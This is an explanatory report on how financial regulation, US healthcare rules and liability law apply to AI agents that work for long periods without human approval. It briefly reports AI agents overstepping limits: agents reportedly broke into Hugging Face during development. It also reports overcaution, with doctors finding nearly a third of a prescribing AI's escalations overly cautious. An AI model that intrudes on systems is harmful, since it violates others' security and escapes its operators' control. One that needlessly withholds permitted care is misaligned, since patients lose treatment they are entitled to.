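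The agent trades from a separate account, and the customer can limit how much it trades at a time. Customers can also choose whether it must ask before each transaction. Someone who sets up a Loop without confirmations and goes on holiday has started an unsupervised multi-day run, though each step is easy.

More than 150,000 customers had already opened accounts for agents with the earlier tool, and by late September agents were making nearly 30 million transactions a day on the platform. If those accounts produced all of that activity, each averaged about 200 transactions a day. At ten seconds each, confirming them would take a customer more than half an hour a day, which is probably why the confirmations are optional.

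Roberts found it unclear who would be liable if an agent traded badly. Robinhood says that hosting agents isn't financial advice, and that a customer who follows one is like someone who asked the internet or a friend. That comparison is reasonable when the agent only suggests a share, but much weaker when the agent buys it unsupervised, because a friend doesn't normally have access to the customer's account, and Robinhood selected the models and built the service.

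The classification could decide whether these runs are possible. If regulators treated a Loop as Robinhood trading at its own discretion, the FINRA rule on prompt written approval of each order might apply, and no brokerage could hire enough people to approve millions of transactions a day. If the customer is the one trading, Robinhood mainly needs to supervise its service reasonably, and whoever sends the orders to the exchange needs the SEC's pre-trade limits. So far the business operates on the second reading. The classification also matters a lot to other brokers, since eToro, Public and Coinbase already let customers connect their own agents.

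### Approval, control and responsibility

Very few of these rules make a person approve an action in advance.

| Rule or guidance | Kind | Effect on an unsupervised multi-day run |
|---|---|---|
| FINRA's rule on material for retail investors | Approval | Holds the material until a supervisor approves it, possibly before the run |
| FINRA's rule on discretionary orders | Control, since the approval follows the order | Needs someone available to approve promptly |
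| FINRA Rule 3110 | Control | No fixed limit, but the firm must be able to defend its supervision |
| SEC market access rule | Control | Orders can flow unattended within hard limits |
| EU algorithmic trading rules | Control | Rules out unwatched trading on a venue |
| US model-risk guidance and the OCC framework | None, as neither is enforceable | Pressure from examiners only |
| UK Senior Managers Regime | Responsibility | No formal limit, but a strong personal reason for caution |
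| MAS guidelines | Control, with responsibility for bought-in AI | None before October 2027 |

Whether a trading agent can run unsupervised overnight depends more on where the firm is located than on how capable the agent is. A US broker can let it trade through the night within hard limits, while an EU firm has to pay at least two people to watch it. At $60 an hour each, that adds $960 to an eight-hour night, however rarely the agent makes mistakes.

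When an agent rewrites a bank's software in a test copy, hardly any of the rules in the table apply until the bank wants to release the result. The bank then has good reason to involve a person, and Knight's failure to update its eighth server is a better argument for doing so than anything in the 2026 guidance.

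## Healthcare rules that reserve decisions for clinicians

Healthcare law more often reserves decisions for a licensed person than financial regulation does, which mostly lets software act on its own within limits. In the United States, only licensed professionals may prescribe drugs, and a growing number of laws let only a clinician refuse coverage on medical grounds. These approval rules cover a fairly narrow set of decisions, and Utah has begun to waive its rules for companies that want to test AI on patients.

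### Who may refuse to pay for treatment

American health insurers require doctors to request approval before many treatments, a process called prior authorization. The insurer decides whether the treatment is medically necessary. The work suits an AI agent because insurers receive thousands of requests, which consist mostly of documents.

California's SB 1120, in effect since January 2025, prohibits AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity, according to the California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025). Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent to evaluate the clinical issues, may determine medical necessity.

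It isn't entirely clear whether an agent may approve requests alone. The words "deny, delay or modify" leave out approvals, and the bill's history suggests that this was deliberate. The version first introduced, the California Legislature's *CA SB1120*, would have required a physician to supervise AI tools that inform decisions to approve, modify or deny requests. But approving a request also means determining that the treatment is necessary, and the sentence that reserves those determinations for clinicians has no exception for approvals. Restricting only denials, delays and modifications better fits the law's purpose of protecting patients from wrongful refusals, so an agent can probably approve requests in California without a clinician.

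The federal rules for Medicare Advantage are clearer. Medicare Advantage plans are private and cover about half of the people in Medicare, the federal insurance mainly for people over 65. If a plan expects to deny all or part of a request as not medically necessary, a physician or another professional with expertise in the relevant field must review it first. Approvals don't need this review. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes federal guidance on insurers' AI as relatively sparse, apart from guardrails for these plans from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare. In 2024 CMS told plans that software could assist with decisions, but that plans had to consider each patient's history and circumstances.

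Nine states had laws on AI in coverage decisions by April 2026, according to a count by the health-policy organisation KFF that Digital Health Insights reported. Most of the state laws restrict refusals only:

- Arizona requires a health care provider to review a request independently before the insurer denies it, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026).
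- Texas requires human oversight of automated refusals, in the description of the National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform*. That is a weaker demand than a clinician's own review.
- Washington has allowed only licensed professionals to deny requests on medical grounds since June 2026. National Law Review adds that the reviewer must evaluate the specific clinical issues.
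- Indiana extended the idea to payments in July 2026. RISE's *AI health insurance laws* explains that a health care professional must review a claim before an insurer downcodes it on the basis of AI alone. Downcoding means paying for a cheaper service than the doctor billed.

Alabama's law, which took effect in October, may go further. It bars coverage decisions made solely by AI, according to *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (Becker's, 2026), and taken literally, that includes approvals.

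The National Health Law Program worries that a federal executive order against state AI laws will weaken enforcement of those laws. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, so insurers still have to comply.

### Ten thousand requests over a weekend

Suppose a Medicare Advantage plan receives 10,000 requests on a Friday. An agent works through them from 6 p.m. that day to 6 p.m. on Monday, approving 9,000 and finding 1,000 that it would deny. If a clinician needs ten minutes to review each possible denial, the review takes about 167 hours and costs $20,000 at an illustrative $120 an hour.

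The requests don't depend on each other, so the agent can queue possible denials for review and keep working. Five clinicians working eight hours a day from 9 a.m. on Monday review 240 a day and finish on Friday morning. Since January 2026, federal rules have given these plans seven calendar days to decide a standard request, so five clinicians are just enough, while four would still have 40 cases left on Friday evening.

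Urgent requests are harder to queue because the plan has at most 72 hours to decide them. One that arrived at 10 a.m. on Friday is due at 10 a.m. on Monday. The agent would have to handle urgent requests first, and the plan would need a clinician on call over the weekend to decide the possible denials. The agent would still work for three days, but it might no longer go 24 hours without human input.

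If clinicians had to review approvals as well as denials, the reviews would take 1,667 hours and cost $200,000, and the plan would need 42 clinicians to finish in time. The agent would then save the plan little beyond paperwork. A denials-only rule leaves nine-tenths of the decisions to the agent, and the plan still has a reason to pay clinicians to review the rest. If they uphold 80% of the proposed denials, a $20 review breaks even on a $25 treatment, and most treatments that need prior authorization cost far more.

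The ten-minute figure is an assumption, and actual reviews may be much shorter. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had signed off on more than 300,000 denials in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. At that speed, one doctor could clear the whole queue in 20 minutes. A rule like Washington's makes such quick approvals harder to defend, because nobody can evaluate a patient's clinical issues in a second.

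One reason to reserve denials for clinicians is that an insurer saves money when it wrongly refuses treatment, while the patient bears the harm. Patients also rarely challenge a refusal. KFF found that people in Medicare Advantage appealed about 12% of denials in 2023, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded at least partly. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the share of all denials that are wrong is likely lower than 80%, but many wrong denials must still go unchallenged.

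Critics' objection that mandatory review delays care is weak here, because the 9,000 patients whose requests the agent approves don't wait for a clinician. If the clinicians reverse 200 of the proposed denials, those patients wait up to a week, but without the rule they would have had to appeal a refusal. Delay matters more with prescriptions, because a patient can run out of a drug while waiting for a doctor to renew it.

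### Utah's test of prescription renewals

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive state rules for a company that wants to test AI. In October 2025 it signed an agreement with Doctronic, which runs a medical chatbot, to let the company's AI renew prescriptions. The service opened in January 2026.

Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes how a prescription renewal works. The patient proves their identity and photographs the label of a current prescription. The software checks the prescription against a national network of prescription records, asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent tests, and applies clinical guidelines. If the renewal looks appropriate, the software sends the prescription to a pharmacy. Complicated cases go to a doctor, and patients and pharmacists can ask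 for one at any time.

The software may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance. The agreement lists 192 drugs, including blood thinners and antidepressants.

In October 2026 Utah added a pilot by Nolla Health, whose app issues first prescriptions for acne creams and similar treatments. Both pilots reduce the doctor's role in stages. The details about Nolla come from ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026).

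| Stage | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A doctor approves every renewal for the first 250 patients | Two doctors approve every prescription for the first 100 patients |
| 2 | A doctor reviews every decision for the next 1,000 patients afterwards | A doctor reviews every case afterwards, for up to 500 patients |
| 3 | A doctor reviews 5–10% of renewals each month | A doctor reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, plus cases with an escalation or side effect |

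Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reported that Doctronic's first stage covers 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, but the figure in the agreement is 250 patients in total. Axios' figure would make the stage much longer.

Each pilot starts with an approval rule and later replaces it with a control rule. By the third stage, the renewal service could run for weeks between reviews of its routine decisions, although each renewal is a short task. A doctor's name can still appear on the prescription, but that doctor may never have looked at the case. Under the agreement, the state won't discipline a doctor who relies on the software and acts only as the named prescriber.

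### Early results and the dispute with the medical board

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time. The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favor, because a second doctor could approve a renewal the first had questioned, but apparently nobody sought a second opinion on renewals the first had accepted.

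The software declined to renew in the other 28% of cases. Doctors who reviewed its clinical escalations considered 31% of them overly cautious. Doctronic says it can adjust the system to approve more. Unless it does, a doctor may still have to handle more than a quarter of requests in the third stage.

The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors and the sample was small, so the state has started an independent evaluation. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, which is a fairer benchmark than perfect agreement. After about three months of operation, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no serious safety incidents, but also no robust evidence of benefit.

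The first stage is too small to rule out rare harm. If none of 250 patients is seriously harmed, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. After 1,250 patients without serious harm, the upper limit falls to about 0.24%, which may still be too high for a blood thinner.

In an April 2026 letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of Doctronic's pilot. The board had learned of the agreement only after the service went live. The members argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the dose, the side effects and whether the drug still works. Without that reassessment, a patient may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) supported them.

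The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. This is a good answer about the first stage, but the board was worried about where the pilot was going, and the later stages remove that review. The state's stronger argument is that it won't begin the second stage until the first has proved consistently safe.

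Doctronic argues that doctors often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, and that all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas. The AI's list of questions could be an improvement if a typical renewal is a quick click by a busy doctor, but it could be worse if a doctor would have noticed that the patient's blood pressure was no longer under control. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) addresses the first comparison by weighing the benefits of access to a patient's health records against how much information clinicians routinely have when they renew prescriptions. The state has since tightened the pilot's requirements on records.

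*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported in July that doctors were still reviewing every Doctronic renewal, though the company expected to move to full automation soon. *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Legion Health, a virtual clinic, also plans a pilot for stable patients by the end of the year. Utah has also asked the medical board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals.

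Before each new stage, Nolla must reach 95% agreement with doctors, have no serious adverse events and get written approval from the state. Doctronic's 91% agreement rate would fall short, though its task of renewing heart drugs is harder than Nolla's task of choosing an acne cream.

### What Utah can't waive

The law professor Sara Gerke points out in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) that a state can waive its own laws but not federal ones. Federal law requires a prescription from a practitioner licensed by law to prescribe the drug, and it is doubtful that a temporary waiver makes software a licensed practitioner. Gerke also asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device, in which case it might need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before use on patients.

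Congress took some decision-support software out of the FDA's control in 2016, as the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. To escape regulation as a device, software must pass four tests:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or certain other signals and patterns.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health care professional or gives them recommendations.
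4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

These tests give companies a reason to keep a clinician involved, because software that recommends treatment may need no FDA review if it shows a doctor its reasons, but may need extensive review if it acts alone. On a plain reading, Doctronic's system could pass in its first stage, when a doctor considers each recommendation, and fail in its third, when the prescription goes straight to the pharmacy. Nolla's app analyses scans of the patient's face, so it would also have difficulty passing the first test.

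The FDA revised its guidance on the tests in January 2026. According to the law firm Hooper, Lundy & Bookman, it will no longer enforce device rules against software merely for giving a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. But when the agency judges whether a clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation, it considers how much time the clinician has and how automated the software is, according to National Law Review. An agent that suggests a drug during a cardiac arrest is therefore more likely to be a device than one that prepares suggestions for Monday's appointments. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical" and that the guidance doesn't address tools for patients.

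The fourth test depends on what the software is intended to let a clinician do. Passing it doesn't show that a busy doctor actually reviews the reasons; experiments would have to measure that.

The FDA can still authorise software that fails these tests, even to work without a clinician, if the evidence is good enough. In April 2018 it did so for IDx-DR, which detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. A staff member in an ordinary clinic photographs the patient's eyes. The software then either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months, and no clinician has to interpret the photographs. In a study of 900 people with diabetes, it correctly identified about 87% of those with more than mild disease and about 90% of those without it.

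Federal device law requires evidence about a particular task but doesn't require a person to be involved. IDx-DR's task is very narrow, and a specialist still decides on the treatment. The maker of a general medical agent would need evidence for many tasks, and would probably want to replace the underlying model before the studies were finished.

The FDA has signalled that, for now, it doesn't plan to intervene in Utah's prescription renewal pilot, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The companies are relying on the agency not to intervene, but it could change its position.

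The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill that Representative David Schweikert introduced in Congress that January, would let AI qualify as a prescriber if a state authorised it and the FDA had approved or cleared it. An earlier version lapsed when the previous Congress ended. The new one hadn't become law by July 2026, when Perrone reported that state and federal law still limited prescribing to licensed professionals. It will lapse too unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

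### Limits on AI therapy

Some states are moving in the opposite direction from Utah. In August 2025 Illinois banned AI from providing therapy or holding therapeutic conversations with clients. A licensed therapist may use it for paperwork, but must review and approve any treatment plan it drafts. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. Nevada passed a law the same year that banned offering AI systems that provide or claim to provide mental health care.

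Queuing an agent's work for later approval helps much less in therapy than it does with coverage requests. An agent can prepare 50 treatment plans over a weekend for a therapist to approve on Monday, but it can't carry on a conversation with a client if each reply has to wait for approval. Illinois has therefore banned AI from providing therapy.

### Medical paperwork that needs no clinician

Much healthcare work involves no medical decision. The State of Utah's presentation lists note-taking, drafting, coding and documentation support among the benefits AI can already deliver when people implement it well. An agent can also book appointments, check insurance coverage, find missing documents and prepare prior authorization requests. The rules on coverage denials, prescribing and therapy don't require a clinician for these tasks, although privacy and fraud laws still apply. A doctor may need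 to sign the note from a visit, but the signature can usually wait until after the run.

Whether a decision is reserved for a clinician depends on the reason for it as well as the action itself. An insurer's agent doesn't judge medical necessity when it rejects a claim because the patient's policy expired in March, but it may well do so when it rejects an operation as cosmetic.

Suppose a hospital leaves an agent to work through 4,000 unpaid claims from Friday evening to Monday morning. The agent can match payments to invoices, correct policy numbers, attach missing records and resubmit the claims. If it suspects that a diagnosis is wrong, it should leave that claim for the doctor who made the diagnosis and continue with the others.

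## Who pays when an agent causes harm

An AI agent has no money and no legal personality, so when it causes damage, a person or company has to pay or the victim gets nothing. Courts mostly decide who pays using rules far older than AI. Few of these rules require a human reviewer, but a company may keep one in the hope that doing so will help if it is sued. Whether it helps depends on the legal basis of the claim.

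Suppose the billing company sells online photo storage and bought its agent from a developer. Over the weekend the agent mistakes 40 paid-up accounts for abandoned ones and deletes the family photos in them. It also offers 312 customers next year's subscription for $5 instead of $50, and 200 of them accept before Monday.

| Basis of the claim | What the victim has to show | What a human reviewer changes |
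|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company took too little care | May prevent the harm, and is evidence of care |
| Responsibility for one's agents | Someone or something acting for the company did wrong | May prevent the harm, but the company also answers for the reviewer's mistakes |
| Contract | The company broke an agreement | May prevent the harm, otherwise nothing |
| EU product liability | An unsafe product caused a kind of damage the law covers | May prevent the harm, but doesn't reduce what the developer owes the victim |

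### Negligence and the unattended barge

A victim who claims negligence has to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the loss. One of the best-known American cases on reasonable care involved an unattended barge. In January 1944, 21 hours after its attendant had gone ashore, the barge broke loose in New York harbour, struck a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour.

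In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution with the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss. This is nearly the inequality used earlier to decide whether a review is worthwhile. The court held that the barge's owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, given how busy the harbour was in wartime. It left open whether someone also had to be aboard at night.

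The same reasoning applies to precautions other than human review. Keeping deleted files for 30 days might cost the storage company $20 and would have saved every photo. Having a clerk spend three minutes checking each of the 40 accounts would cost $120 at the usual $60 an hour, and the clerk could still miss some mistakes. A court would probably consider it more careless to skip the backup than the clerk's review.

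If a clerk did approve the deletions, the company can offer that as evidence of care. But logs showing that the clerk approved all 40 in one minute may help the customers more than the company.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that it couldn't have foreseen the harm, that something else caused it, or that somebody else was partly at fault. The law doesn't require a human reviewer, but a company can't escape liability by pointing out that it left the agent unsupervised.

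### Answering for what software does

In law, an agent is a person or company that acts on someone else's behalf, and employers generally have to pay for wrongs their employees commit at work. Software can't be careless in the legal sense, so courts tend to treat its output as the company's own.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for wrong information from its website's chatbot. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, had asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, ruled out applications after the trip. Air Canada refused to pay and argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told him.

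In Moffatt v. Air Canada, the tribunal called the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions "a remarkable submission". It held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot's replies, and awarded Moffatt about C$812 including interest and fees. The airline was liable for negligent misrepresentation because it hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. A person checking each reply would have caught the mistake, but the tribunal didn't require that much oversight.

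The UK's consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, takes a similar view in its March guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026). It says a business is responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company built the agent. Fines for breaking consumer law can reach 10% of worldwide turnover.

The CMA also tells businesses to keep a human in the loop, though its examples are looser than a rule requiring human approval. For an agent that processes refunds, it wants someone with suitable experience to review the agent's exchanges with customers regularly, and the business to fix any problem quickly. A review on Monday morning might be enough for 312 refunds, but it would be harder to defend if the agent had contacted 300,000 people by then.

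Four UK regulators have since issued a joint statement, dated 30 October, on how existing law applies to personal AI agents, which act for consumers (DRCF, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy*, 2026). The four are the CMA, the FCA, the data-protection regulator (ICO) and the communications regulator (Ofcom), which cooperate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). In a letter to ministers on 16 November, the DRCF (2026) set out what the four expect of firms that sell these agents.

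According to Neely's *AI agents* (2026), the ICO had already said that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". This is close to California's position, though the ICO was describing enquiries into AI developers and had not found anyone in breach.

Adding a reviewer can even make a company easier to sue. If the storage company's clerk carelessly approves the 40 deletions, the customers can point to an employee's mistake, and the company is liable for it however well it trained the clerk. Without the clerk, they would have to show that the company was careless in some other way, for example in how it tested the agent. They often could, so this is a poor reason to drop the clerk.

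### When the software's maker is the agent

*Mobley v. Workday*, a case in a federal court in California, applies the law of agency to the company that supplies the software. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's hiring platform and got none of them. Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in 2023 for discrimination based on race, age and disability. Workday denies discriminating and argues that its customers make the hiring decisions.

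In July 2024 the judge in Mobley v. Workday let the main claims proceed. Anti-discrimination law covers an employer's agents, and the judge held that Workday could count as an agent if employers had given it the job of rejecting applicants. Mobley had received one rejection at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after applying, which suggested that no recruiter had been involved. In May 2025 the judge allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether Workday had discriminated.

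A human reviewer could change who pays in this kind of case. If recruiters really decide each application, it is harder to argue that employers delegated the decision to Workday. The employers would still be liable if the recruiters' decisions were discriminatory, so an employer that adds a real reviewer may protect its supplier more than itself.

### Contracts made overnight

A company that breaks a contract usually has to pay, even if it was careful. When software makes the deal, it is harder to decide whether a contract exists, because no person at the company agreed to that particular deal.

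Singapore's highest court dealt with this in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). B2C2 used an automatic program to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine left the exchange short of offers, so B2C2's program used a fallback price written into its code and sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades.

Most of the judges held that the contracts were valid and that Quoine had broken its agreement with B2C2 by reversing the trades. Quoine argued that B2C2 must have known the trades were a mistake. Because the trades were made by programs, which have no knowledge of their own, the court looked at what B2C2's programmer had known and intended, and found no plan to exploit such a mistake.

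The storage company would probably have to honour the 200 renewals, at a cost of $9,000, unless the customers realised that $5 was an error. A clerk who had to approve the offers before they went out could have prevented this loss, but a review on Monday would be too late.

Companies can also use contracts to shift the loss to the customer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves losses from an AI agent with the client. Companies have less freedom to do this when the client is a consumer. When Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the UK on 24 November, the CMA (2026) pointed out that the agent's terms had to be fair and that Meta must not mislead customers about it.

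### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products whether or not they were careless. It replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products first sold or used in the EU after 8 December 2026.

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) now counts software as a product. Its recitals include AI systems and software that customers use only through the cloud, and they treat an AI system's provider as its manufacturer. The storage company is therefore not liable under the directive for an agent it merely bought, but it would be if it had built the agent for its own use, put its own name on it as the maker, or substantially modified it. Free open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially.

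Only people can claim, not companies, and only for certain kinds of damage:

- death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it exclusively for work;
- the destruction or corruption of data that isn't used for work.

The customers who lost family photos can claim compensation from the agent's developer, such as the cost of recovering the files. A customer who can download a free backup has no recovery cost to claim. Under the directive, a wedding photographer who stored clients' pictures in the same service cannot claim for them, and the storage company cannot claim its $9,000.

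Under the directive, lost money, discrimination and privacy breaches don't give rise to a claim by themselves. This excludes most of what can go wrong when an agent does office work, including misdirected refunds and unfair rejections of job applicants. The directive matters much more for an agent that gives medical advice or controls machinery.

### Proving that an agent was defective

A product is defective if it isn't as safe as the public is entitled to expect, or as the law requires. Courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after it is sold. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A developer therefore can't avoid liability by arguing that nobody programmed the agent to delete paid-up accounts.

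The developer can't rely on a warning either. Under the recitals, listing a defective product's dangers isn't enough to make it safe, and a user's lapse of concentration counts as foreseeable. Their example is someone operating machinery, but a lawyer could extend it to a clerk who stops reading approval requests after the thirtieth. If that argument succeeds, telling customers in the manual to check every deletion won't protect the developer from liability.

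Victims usually can't see how a product works, so the directive helps them get evidence. Once a customer presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court must order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, to the extent necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and require the developer to present the evidence in an understandable form. For an agent that took five thousand actions, that might mean a summary of the steps that led to the deletions.

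The disclosure duty may help less with agents than with other products, because it covers evidence that the defendant has, and the storage company may be the only one with the logs. The directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law.

The customer still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the court must presume a defect in three situations. The first is when the developer fails to disclose the evidence. The second is when the product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use, which probably covers an agent deleting paying customers' photos. The third is when the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the customer suffered, which includes lacking the means to keep logs where the law requires them. Once the defect is established, the court presumes that it caused any damage typical of such a defect.

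If proof is still excessively difficult because the technology is complex, the customer only has to show that a defect or the causal link is likely, and doesn't have to explain how the AI works to do this. The developer can rebut all of these presumptions.

The presumption about safety rules gives the AI Act some force in compensation claims. If a provider leaves out the stop button that Article 14 requires, and the agent then injures someone, a court could presume that the agent was defective. But most of the uses listed in Annex III threaten people's jobs or finances, and the directive doesn't cover those losses, so the Act should matter in these claims mainly for products such as medical devices.

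A developer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although countries can restrict this defence. It is also not normally liable if the defect arose after the sale, unless a software update under its control caused it.

If the storage company's clerk approved the deletions, the developer still owes the customers the full amount. Under Article 13, a third party's act or omission doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. National law might let the developer recover some of the money from the storage company afterwards. The customers' own carelessness can reduce their claim, but a contract can't. A human reviewer therefore reduces the developer's liability to customers under this directive only by catching mistakes before they cause damage.

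### Which countries are ready

EU countries have to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and some will miss that deadline. In August, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve other countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress.

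Germany's parliament scheduled its vote on modernising product liability law for 8 October (Hausding, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). Sweden's parliament planned to vote on 25 November on a new product liability law that would start on 1 January 2027, about three weeks late (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026).

A directive doesn't directly create duties between private parties. If a country is late in putting it into national law, its courts will mostly have to apply the old law, though they must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as the old wording allows. Someone harmed in Sweden by an agent first sold in mid-December might therefore have a weaker claim than someone harmed in Hungary.

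Agents already on the market stay under the old rules for now. Under the recitals, a substantially modified product counts as a new one, even if the change comes from an update or the system's own learning. Many agents will therefore come under the new rules once their developers give them much stronger models, provided the change creates new risks that the original risk assessment didn't foresee.

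### The directive that the Commission withdrew

In 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for cases that product liability leaves out. It would have helped victims who had to prove fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and could have presumed that a company's fault caused the AI's harmful output. Such faults included a deployer's failure to monitor a high-risk system as its instructions required, so the directive would have given companies a financial reason to take human oversight seriously.

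The Commission dropped the proposal from its work programme on 11 February 2025, and Bauer finds that no replacement has been put forward. The European Parliament debated reviving the proposal on 22 October 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialists and Greens wanted a new liability law, while the centre-right thought Europe needed less regulation.

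Arba Kokalari, a centre-right MEP, argued that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. Her argument doesn't address the main complaint, because a fine paid to a regulator doesn't compensate an applicant whom an agent wrongly rejected.

### Developer, deployer or user

The best argument for making developers pay is that they can fix a fault once for everybody. If a fault costs $50,000 to remove, and 1,000 customers would each have to spend $100 guarding against it, the developer can prevent the harm for half of what the customers would spend in total. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which nobody would hesitate to blame the manufacturer.

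But unlike a charger, an agent can be put to many uses, and its risks depend heavily on what its deployer lets it do. The storage company decided to let the agent delete accounts, and could have kept a backup. The developer may not have known that the agent had access to photos. Making the deployer pay gives it a reason to set sensible limits, which the developer can't set for every customer.

The case for making users bear the loss is weakest when they are consumers, who can't test an agent or negotiate its terms. A user's permission also doesn't settle whether an agent may do something. Amazon sued Perplexity in 2025 over an agent that logs in to customers' Amazon accounts and shops for them. In March 2026 a federal judge in California ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out of those accounts, finding it likely that the company needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's. Under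 that reasoning, Perplexity would have needed Amazon's permission even if the customer had approved every purchase. An appeals court soon put the order on hold.

Courts can also split the loss. In 2019 a Tesla driver in Florida who was using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance software, reached for a dropped phone. The car went through a junction, killing one person and seriously injuring another. Tesla blamed the driver, who was supposed to be supervising. In August 2025 a jury found the driver two-thirds responsible and Tesla one-third, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Autopilot isn't an AI agent in the sense used here, but the case suggests that a developer can't count on a human supervisor to take all the blame.

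Agents often involve a longer chain of companies. One company trains the model, another builds the agent, a third runs it and a fourth supplies its tools. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the many-hands problem, and argue that making providers disclose information doesn't solve it. The Product Liability Directive partly addresses the problem by making liable companies jointly responsible. The victim can claim full compensation from one of them, which can then seek to recover the others' shares.

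The directive does little about harm caused during development. OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, according to Stanciuc. Hugging Face couldn't claim under the directive because it isn't a natural person, and because a manufacturer isn't liable for a product it never put on the market or into service. For this reason, Van Sparrentak wants a liability law that covers testing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested liability rules for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

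*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) traces the renewed calls for liability rules to recent incidents with agents, some of which occurred before the agents were commercially released. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that the main gaps in liability concern model developers. Deployers are easier to hold liable under existing law because the victim has usually dealt with them directly.

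### The moral crumple zone

In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how the human operator nearest to a failing automated system can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a system they barely control. This protects the system's reputation and the company behind it, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

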